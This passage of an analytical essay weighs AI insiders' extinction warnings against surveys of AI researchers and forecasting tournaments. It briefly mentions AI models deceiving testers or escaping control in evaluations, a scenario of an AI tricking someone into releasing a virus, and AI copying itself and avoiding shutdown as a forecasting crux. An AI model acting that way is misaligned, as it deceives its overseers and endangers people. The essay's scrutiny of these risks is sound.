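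Alexander's history also shows that a company can employ sincerely worried people and still put business first. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of AI companies to work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Alexander describes years of conflict between Amodei's side and Brockman's, and says that Brockman's side usually won.

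Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb is strongest against the theory that the warnings are hype. Big Technology argues that the warnings encourage politicians to block data centres just when the companies need fast growth to justify their share prices. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promoting his plan to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, a response no sensible marketing department would want. If talk of extinction sold AI, Meta would have had the same reason to use it, but none of its leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023.

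It works less well against the theory about regulation. Ghaffary reports that AI companies have called for a watchdog to vet models, and a large company can afford that scrutiny more easily than a small one. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they wanted the shops closed. An AI executive can have both kinds of motive at once. Hooker makes a similar complaint about executives who say AI must stop but "I'm the only one who gets to keep going". She has an interest too, because her company could be one of those shut out.

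Alexander has a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies made up the danger. But he doesn't show that the rules the companies propose are fair to competitors, and a legislator who fully believes the warning should still check whether they are.

### Reasons to speak and reasons to keep quiet

Staff with shares will lose money if their warnings lead to a pause, which gives them a reason to say nothing. But an employee's interests can differ from the company's. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Coxon told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from pushing up the company's value.

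Coxon may gain in other ways. Big Technology points out that people who speak out against AI companies can get podcast appearances, book deals and lobbying jobs, but adds that this doesn't invalidate their warnings. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Doing that in the hope of a book deal would have been a strange gamble, particularly for someone almost unknown.

Public statements can also misrepresent what staff think because some stay quiet. After press reports in 2024, OpenAI stopped asking departing staff for promises like the one Kokotajlo refused to make, but employees still depend on their managers for pay and references. That may keep worried employees quiet at a company in a hurry. At Anthropic, where the head of alignment science writes that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, a sceptic might find it just as awkward to disagree.

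Hooker asks why Altman and Amodei don't act on their fears, since they control the technology. But OpenAI says it has slowed parts of its development and paused some internal training for safety reasons. Marks's explanation for why the companies haven't stopped is plausible but incomplete. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it stays in front and 15% if a careless rival takes the lead. By its own estimate, carrying on reduces the risk. But a company that cared only about profit would carry on too, and could offer the same figures as an excuse. Carrying on is therefore poor evidence of whether a company's fears are sincere.

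### Knowledge of models and knowledge of the world

Inside knowledge is most valuable on how current models behave and how well attempts to control them are working. Companies also see what their users ask for. Gulf News reports that Anthropic blocked a request for help with research to make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, progressively more harmful. Nobody outside the company could have discovered this, but a virologist is better placed than Anthropic's software engineers to judge whether the research would have worked. Marcus complains about this gap in knowledge.

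Coxon has admitted on X that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" for how AI would end humanity. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, offered one in a CNN report that Scripps News carried. He said a much smarter AI could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus, since scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run. A company can confirm from its records that scientists do ask, but those records can't show that the virus would work or reach everyone on Earth. Heidy Khlaaf objects in the same report that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. She used to work at OpenAI, so working at an AI company doesn't lead everyone to Coxon's conclusion.

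On some questions, the best-informed people work outside AI companies. According to Gulf News, a 2025 RAND report found that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in command systems. RAND warned that this could change if armed forces make AI part of the decision to launch. Emil Michael must know far more than Coxon about where the US military is putting AI. If he had told the conference that the military was keeping AI out of launch decisions, he would have given people a much better reason to worry less.

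Axios explains that inside an AI company, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. It then compares this to Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. The comparison makes Hubinger's figure sound better founded than it is, because Boeing has decades of records on how often aircraft fail and why. Hubinger has no such records for superintelligence, and his knowledge of alignment research can't make up for their absence.

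### What companies could publish

Marks says that AI models often misbehave seriously. For each model, including unreleased ones, Anthropic could publish the number of test runs, the number in which the model tried to deceive its testers or escape their control, and the full records of those runs. Outsiders could then see whether the problem was getting better or worse and look for innocent explanations that the company had missed.

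The companies would still be choosing the tests, so outsiders need access too. Anthropic has said it will bring in evaluators from Faculty, an AI company that Accenture owns, but Mesazhi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave the BBC a date for outside evaluators to start. More than 100 people who work in AI have signed a letter asking for these evaluators to be "meaningfully independent" of the companies. If a company pays its evaluators and can veto their findings, the public still has to trust the company. Some results, such as instructions for making a pathogen, are too dangerous to publish, but government virologists could examine them and publish their conclusions.

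An anonymous survey of all staff, run by someone outside the companies, would be a much better guide than replies on X to what the people building AI think. It should report results by team and seniority, include how many people didn't answer, and record when each person became worried. If Marks is right that senior staff are more concerned, that may be because they see more, or because many of Anthropic's earliest employees joined because they were already concerned about AI.

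Before training a new model, researchers could also write down what they expect it to be able to do, then publish those predictions after its release. Outsiders could make predictions at the same time using only public information. If the researchers did no better, their private knowledge would be less useful than Coxon's supporters assume, even for predicting what the next model can do.

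## What surveys of AI researchers show, and whom they ask

Nobody seems to have run the anonymous survey of company staff that would test Coxon's claim. Several teams have surveyed people who publish AI research, but two of the largest surveys appear to contradict each other. AI Impacts, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, found that about half of its respondents put the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 10% or more. A team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, and only about 3% of the answers mentioned existential risk.

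### The main surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal, and offered $50 for answering. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports on the fourth round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

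O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues believe the UCL survey, which they describe in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), is the largest of AI researchers so far. It had 4,260 participants, 71% of them with doctorates, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading thousands of answers to an open question and sorting them by hand.

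The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of a smaller panel. The panel had members from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers.

| Survey | Who was invited | Answers | Response rate | Fieldwork | Question | Result |
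|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2022 authors at six publication venues; 18,459 working email addresses | 2,778, of whom 1,321 got this question | 15% | October 2023 | Probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; 47% gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts 2024 (Portfolio) | 2023 authors at the same venues; 19,874 email addresses | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3%; 51% gave at least 10%, counting all three versions of the question |
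| UCL (Karanam) | AI researchers chosen by the team; answers came from more than 90 countries | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | 4% | Summer 2024 | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% of answers mentioned existential risk |
| MIT (MIT AI Risk Initiative) | A panel of experts from research, government, industry and civil society | 272 | Not comparable | Late 2025 | Probability that each of 24 risks causes catastrophic harm by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of the 24 |

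A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. People sometimes misread it. For example, the Astral Codex Ten post *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* says that 5% of the experts in the 2016 survey predicted an extremely bad outcome, when the median expert had given such an outcome a 5% chance.

The median answer in AI Impacts' surveys doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved much less than that suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumped when the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%.

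MIT's results, which sound the most alarming, are about catastrophe rather than existential risk. The panel's threshold for catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. Grey and Segerie use the same word for harm that reaches a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 times as many people. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. Someone could give AI-assisted cyberattacks a 10% chance of passing the panel's threshold by 2030 and still agree with LeCun about extinction.

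The MIT team used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But after three rounds the experts have influenced one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their judgments passed Goldman's test of independence.

All of these answers predate the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the technology site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Almost half still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With so few respondents, the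 30% figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Playtech reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it.

### How 3% and 51% can both be right

The UCL team asked researchers what worried them most, while AI Impacts asked how likely a particular disaster was. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still answer the UCL question with "misinformation", because it is already happening. If the two surveys' respondents had similar opinions, nearly half of all researchers would give extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance without mentioning it as a main worry.

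AI Impacts' own results fit this explanation. Like UCL, it found that misinformation worries more researchers than runaway AI does. In 2024 it also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. According to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios in which a powerful AI has the wrong goals.

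The subtitle of Karanam's article goes too far in saying that the UCL survey suggests researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat. By the same reasoning, researchers hardly care about bias, which 4.5% of answers mentioned, or about AI's use of energy and other resources, which 1.4% mentioned. Few people would accept that conclusion, since both are central subjects in AI ethics. An open question that allows dozens of worries will produce a small percentage for nearly all of them, and even the most common worry in this survey, malicious use, reached only 10.6%.

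The 3.4% also depends on how Karanam sorted the answers. She had separate categories for worries about the alignment and control of AI (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Some answers went into more than one category, so the four together cover between 4% and 10% of answers. Karanam acknowledges that more people were worried about control than the 3% figure shows. But some respondents clearly rejected the idea. One was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" but feared what people would do with much simpler systems.

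Even so, the UCL result is a reason to doubt how firmly researchers hold the probabilities they give AI Impacts. One might expect someone who believed there was a one-in-ten chance of losing everything to mention it when asked what worries them. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. More than half said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Many of the 5% and 10% answers are probably quick guesses by people who don't dismiss the danger but rarely think about it.

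Those guesses don't imply one policy either. When asked in 2024 what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace and 34% a slower one. Most of the rest chose the current pace.

### How much the wording matters

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One version was about AI advances in general, and another was only about disasters that happen because people can't control advanced AI. The general version covers those disasters too, so its probability should be at least as high, but the median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the narrower one. The gap is smaller than the medians make it look, because 51% of respondents answered at least 10% on the narrower version and 47% did on the general one. It still suggests that mentioning loss of control makes the danger easier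 to imagine.

All respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. If anything, one would expect the first figure to be higher, because respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and could count disasters other than extinction. People seem to give a disaster a lower probability when they must also assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

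The same problem affects their predictions of when powerful AI will arrive. Respondents in 2023 gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, they gave the same odds for 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the two dates are almost 70 years apart.

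A more serious worry is that people write 5% when they mean something tiny. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, members of the public gave estimates nearly a million times lower after seeing examples such as the one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads its surveys, replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million and wants to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and has no obvious reason to write 5%. That seems right about the median, though it leaves open whether the same researchers would have written 1% after reading about lightning.

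Besides extinction, the question covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which Grace included to count futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. She admits that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and some respondents' comments suggest that it may be a small part. The January 2024 headlines about a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, mentioned in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, left out disempowerment.

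### Dietterich's refusal

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

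He is right that the question about five long-run results made this assumption. But the three extinction questions didn't, and their averages were higher, so the assumption can't explain the worrying results. AI Impacts also says that half of its respondents considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction came up, even as an example.

Dietterich's other complaint is harder to answer. He doesn't think most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and AI Impacts didn't ask them to justify their numbers. The median respondent spent about 16 minutes on the entire survey. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part but later regretted it, because the questions gave no mechanism by which AI would cause extinction. Gebru objects to the forecasts on similar grounds.

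Grace replies that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about existential risk, and that the survey shows this to be false. She calls the numbers rough estimates that should prompt more careful analysis. Dietterich's complaint does little to weaken these modest claims. It is a much stronger objection to citing the survey as evidence that the risk really is 5%, because thousands of quick guesses can be wrong in the same direction.

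Critics also point out that some of AI Impacts' funding comes from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism. Grace says she has little reason to please any particular funder because money for such surveys has been easy to find. The funding is a fair reason to check the surveys' wording, which critics can do because AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data.

### People who didn't answer

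Refusals like Dietterich's can also bias the results. If researchers who think the risk is silly tend to ignore the survey, the results will exaggerate how worried the field is.

Suppose a survey team invites 1,000 researchers, 150 of them (15%) answer, and 60 of those (40%) report a high risk. Without further assumptions, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 850 would have reported a high risk, to 91%, if all of them would have. The same calculation gives a range of about 5% to 95% for AI Impacts' 2024 result. For the UCL survey, where only 4% responded, the share who would mention existential risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%.

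If the true share in the example were 20%, half of what the answers suggest, worried researchers would have to be nearly three times as likely to answer as everyone else. The 60 who answered would be 30% of the 200 worried researchers, while the 90 other respondents would be about 11% of the remaining 800.

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent such a gap. Their invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and they sent several reminders. They decided to pay everyone after a trial in which people offered $50 answered much more often than people offered nothing. Some recipients could still have guessed the subject from the team's names or links to earlier surveys. In 2022, though, Grace had tested invitations with different logos, including that of Yudkowsky's institute, and found no consistent effect on how many people replied.

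She and her colleagues also checked for bias afterwards by comparing public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who answered as among those who didn't, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the people invited overall. These differences would matter only if the groups had different opinions about the risk, and mostly they didn't. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of the people invited.

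Some people opened the survey and left without answering anything, as Dietterich may have done; 492 did so in 2023. Even if all of them had put the risk at zero, including them would lower the share giving at least 10% from 47% to about 40%. Almost everyone who started answering finished, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction.

The best check on the headline figure is the median among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts looked at this group separately and found that its median was also 5%, so it is very unlikely that a few committed worriers produced the headline figure. The check can't rule out that sceptics avoided the survey, because a researcher can dismiss a topic without having thought much about it.

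AI Impacts asked people who declined the 2024 survey why, but only 12 replied. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they disliked what such research might lead to, such as more attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. A better check would be to pick a few hundred non-respondents at random and pay them enough that most would answer. This would be more useful than another round of the full survey, and Grace accepts that AI Impacts could do something like it.

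AI Impacts did more than UCL to measure who was missing. Grace says the UCL team reported no attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. She is criticising a rival survey, but AI Impacts' 15% response rate is much higher than UCL's 4%. Anyone who rejects AI Impacts' results because too few people answered has even more reason to doubt UCL's 3% figure.

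### Whether employer predicts concern

In the 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among both academics and industry researchers. When asked about long-run outcomes, both groups also gave the worst outcome a median probability of 5%, though industry researchers gave slightly more probability to good outcomes than academics did. In the UCL survey, similar proportions of academics and industry researchers mentioned existential risk.

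These surveys don't support the idea that university researchers are calm and company researchers alarmed, or the reverse. But the comparison is rough. Groups with equal medians can still differ by several points, as the change between 2023 and 2024 shows. And "industry" includes anyone at a company who publishes AI research, so a data scientist at a bank may count the same as someone training models at Anthropic.

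Alexander cites the 2024 round, a large survey, against the corporate-plot theories, and Astral Codex Ten describes its respondents as mostly academics with no company affiliation. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in its sample. Those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds researchers to survey. The responses therefore can't show whether company researchers are equally worried.

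Other characteristics predicted respondents' answers better than their type of employer did. In 2023 the median estimate was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the question may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more. Severin Field's 2025 survey of AI experts looks more closely at what more worried and less worried experts know.

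The size of this difference is uncertain because two tables in the appendix to the paper by Grace and colleagues conflict, which the journal's referees apparently missed. In one, 71% of respondents who had thought a lot about the subject put the chance of an extremely bad result above 10%. In the other, what seems to be the same group has a median of 5% on the same question. If most of a group answered above 10%, its median would also be above 10%, so the two figures can't both be right.

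An older survey also suggests that estimates vary by field. Between 2012 and 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. People in philosophy of AI and similarly speculative fields gave about 20%, and technical AI researchers about 7%, according to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. The gap may exist because people who already find the question important choose the more speculative fields.

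Seniority made little difference in the 2023 survey. About 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those who had worked in their field for at least 20 years. Ranking researchers by citations, as MacDonald does, would therefore barely change the figure. Marks's remark that senior staff are more concerned may be true of Anthropic, but not of published AI researchers in general.

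### Who isn't asked

Results can vary greatly depending on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey. Their median answer before the event was around 50%, ten times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. The attendees had chosen to come, and they answered a slightly differently worded question more than two years after the researchers did.

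AI Impacts avoids that kind of self-selection by starting from a fixed list of recent authors, known as a sampling frame. The survey can't count anyone outside the list, however many people on it reply. Independent researchers who publish on LessWrong are left out, however good their work is, unless they also have a paper at one of the six venues. METR's researchers now have a paper at NeurIPS, which could put them on the list, but most of Yudkowsky's writing wouldn't qualify him.

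Many critics of the forecasts are missing too. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper with Gebru, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics, such as FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency. Adding FAccT would probably lower the share of very worried respondents, though nobody has measured by how much. Mitchell ignored her own invitation to the survey because she doesn't usually respond when strangers ask her to do extra work.

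Bender's field, computational linguistics, has its own conferences, which AI Impacts doesn't cover either. A separate 2022 survey of researchers who publish there got only 327 responses from a target population of 6,323. Of those who responded, 36% agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That is a surprisingly large share in the field of one of the forecasts' best-known critics.

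A list of machine-learning authors includes almost no social scientists, virologists or arms-control specialists, even though the forecasts depend partly on what these people know. The MIT panel included people from government, finance and civil society, but the MIT team chose them and didn't ask them about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's panels, which included specialists in nuclear and biological risks, come closer to the right mixture of people.

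## Whether experts forecast AI better than others

Surveys show what researchers believe about AI, but not how well they predict it. One way to test this is to also ask people about nearer events and wait to see who was right. Psychologists had tested experts this way for decades before anyone tried it with existential risk. They found that long experience makes people good judges in some kinds of work but barely helps in others.

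### When experience helps

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein thought very differently about experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly people judge probabilities, while Klein had studied fire commanders who make good decisions within seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined why they disagreed and settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The work must be regular enough that certain signs usually come before certain outcomes, and the expert must have many chances to learn those signs, with quick and clear feedback.

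A nurse who cares for premature babies can sometimes spot an infection developing before blood tests show it, because she has seen many such babies and soon finds out whether she was right. Stock pickers get quick feedback too, but they can't learn much from it because share prices already reflect most of what anyone could know. Kahneman and Klein warn outsiders not to judge skill by confidence, since people without real skill often feel just as sure of themselves.

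In politics, as in stock picking, expertise has done little to improve predictions. From the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reports that they did little better than chance and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend will continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate about their own region than well-read outsiders, and the experts journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate than the others.

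Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments with US government funding and found that a small number of amateurs, the first superforecasters, predicted world events unusually well year after year. But their record comes from short-run questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the average question in one large comparison with other forecasters stayed open for 214 days.

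Human extinction meets neither of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. It has never happened, so nobody has been able to learn its warning signs, and forecasters who wrongly predicted survival would not survive to learn from the mistake. The best available substitute is to see who predicts AI well over a few years, then judge how well that accuracy carries over to their longer forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

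The Forecasting Research Institute, run by Tetlock, Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts, most of whom had published or worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

Karger describes the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. Then they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged these teams, and in the fourth each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and they wrote more than five million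 words.

Paying people for correctly predicting extinction would be pointless, because nobody could collect the money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, most of the tournament's prizes were instead for arguments that persuaded others, accurate forecasts of smaller events, such as a limited nuclear exchange, and correct guesses about what others would answer. Rewarding those guesses gives people a reason to think hard about a question that nobody can score yet.

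The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. These were the median estimates:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| An asteroid or other natural event causes extinction | about 0.004% | about 0.004% |
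| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups gave almost identical estimates for natural dangers, where past events provide a usable rate. Karger takes this as a sign that the experts weren't simply gloomier about everything. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Part of a person's P(doom) may therefore reflect how fragile they think civilisation is, regardless of what they know about AI.

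The groups were closer on how capable AI would become. The experts expected an advanced AI system, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, by 2046, and the superforecasters expected one by 2060. They disagreed much more about how such systems would affect the world. The experts gave a 25% chance that the global economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2–3%.

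### Why so few people changed their minds

Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, even though participants were offered money for persuading the other side. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants mainly looked for evidence that supported what they already thought, and that they had less reason to resist doing so on distant questions, where no result would soon embarrass them. The most worried participants fit this account, since their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range ones weren't, and they overestimated how worried other people would be.

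The participants who were best at guessing other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This supports the lower estimates only if people who know what others think also know more about the world. The group's 2022 forecast of AI's progress in mathematics proved much too cautious, so someone who guessed it perfectly would still have had a poor forecast of that progress.

Participants explained the deadlock in different ways. One wrote in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that most of the worried camp had only a "surface level understanding of ML" (machine learning) and hadn't dealt with serious critics such as the researcher Quintin Pope. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster and one of the more worried participants, complained that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many of the superforecasters he met suspected recent progress was the same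 kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes.

Both complaints could be fair, since a tournament about every kind of catastrophe may not attract many people who train neural networks. A biology expert admitted copying other people's answers on the AI questions. Another participant denied being a superforecaster, despite believing the organisers had counted them as one, and said only about a third of the group had joined the discussion. These are a few commenters' memories, but the drop-out rates also suggest that many people lost interest. About half the experts (51%) left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

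The experts who took part weren't representative of their fields either. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their 3% estimate therefore may not reflect what AI specialists in general believed. But AI Impacts' survey a year later found a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, which suggests that the tournament's experts weren't very unusual.

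### Worried and sceptical forecasters try again

Some readers thought the two sides would have agreed if they had spent more time on AI and argued with better opponents. In April and May 2023 the Institute tested this with 22 people. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The eleven worried participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists. Most of them were recommended by members of the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

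The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments well. Misunderstanding therefore can't explain much of what happened to their estimates:

| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
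|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six attributed this to the public and political response to AI risk after GPT-4's release, so the sceptics don't deserve much credit for the change.

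Both groups expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outthink people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. They still disagreed widely when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity. The worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the disagreement wasn't mainly about whether a few people on remote islands would survive.

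Timing mattered much more. When asked when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group gave a median answer of 2045 and the sceptics 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in human well-being, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues found that many sceptics considered even their own low estimates alarming, including one who wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

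The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps and no real examples. The worried group reasoned from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Eight weeks of discussion barely changed either group's starting assumptions.

### What might change their minds by 2030

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with answers due by 2030 that would change somebody's estimate. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would be somewhat less concerned if no such finding appeared by 2030. Judging by the participants' answers, resolving this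 question would close only about 1.2 points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worrier.

One reason is arithmetical. Someone's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried forecaster at 25% who sees a 20% chance of some reassuring development. If it would lower her estimate to 6.2%, its absence has to raise her estimate to 29.7%:

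0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

By the same rule, a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't give it more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the full 0.1%. Sceptics therefore have to expect small changes in their estimates, however open-minded they are. A surprise could still change those estimates a great deal.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is closer to the real-world evidence the sceptics wanted than anything available in 2023, but breaking into a website isn't enough to settle the METR question. Nobody seems to have asked the 22 participants what they think now.

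### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. It reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and that both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

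But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods: assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had lost to similar methods. The simple methods had an advantage here, since many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat extending the trend either.

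Progress in AI surprised both groups. Three questions were about scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (dozens of school and professional subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). A fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

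| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten cited a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

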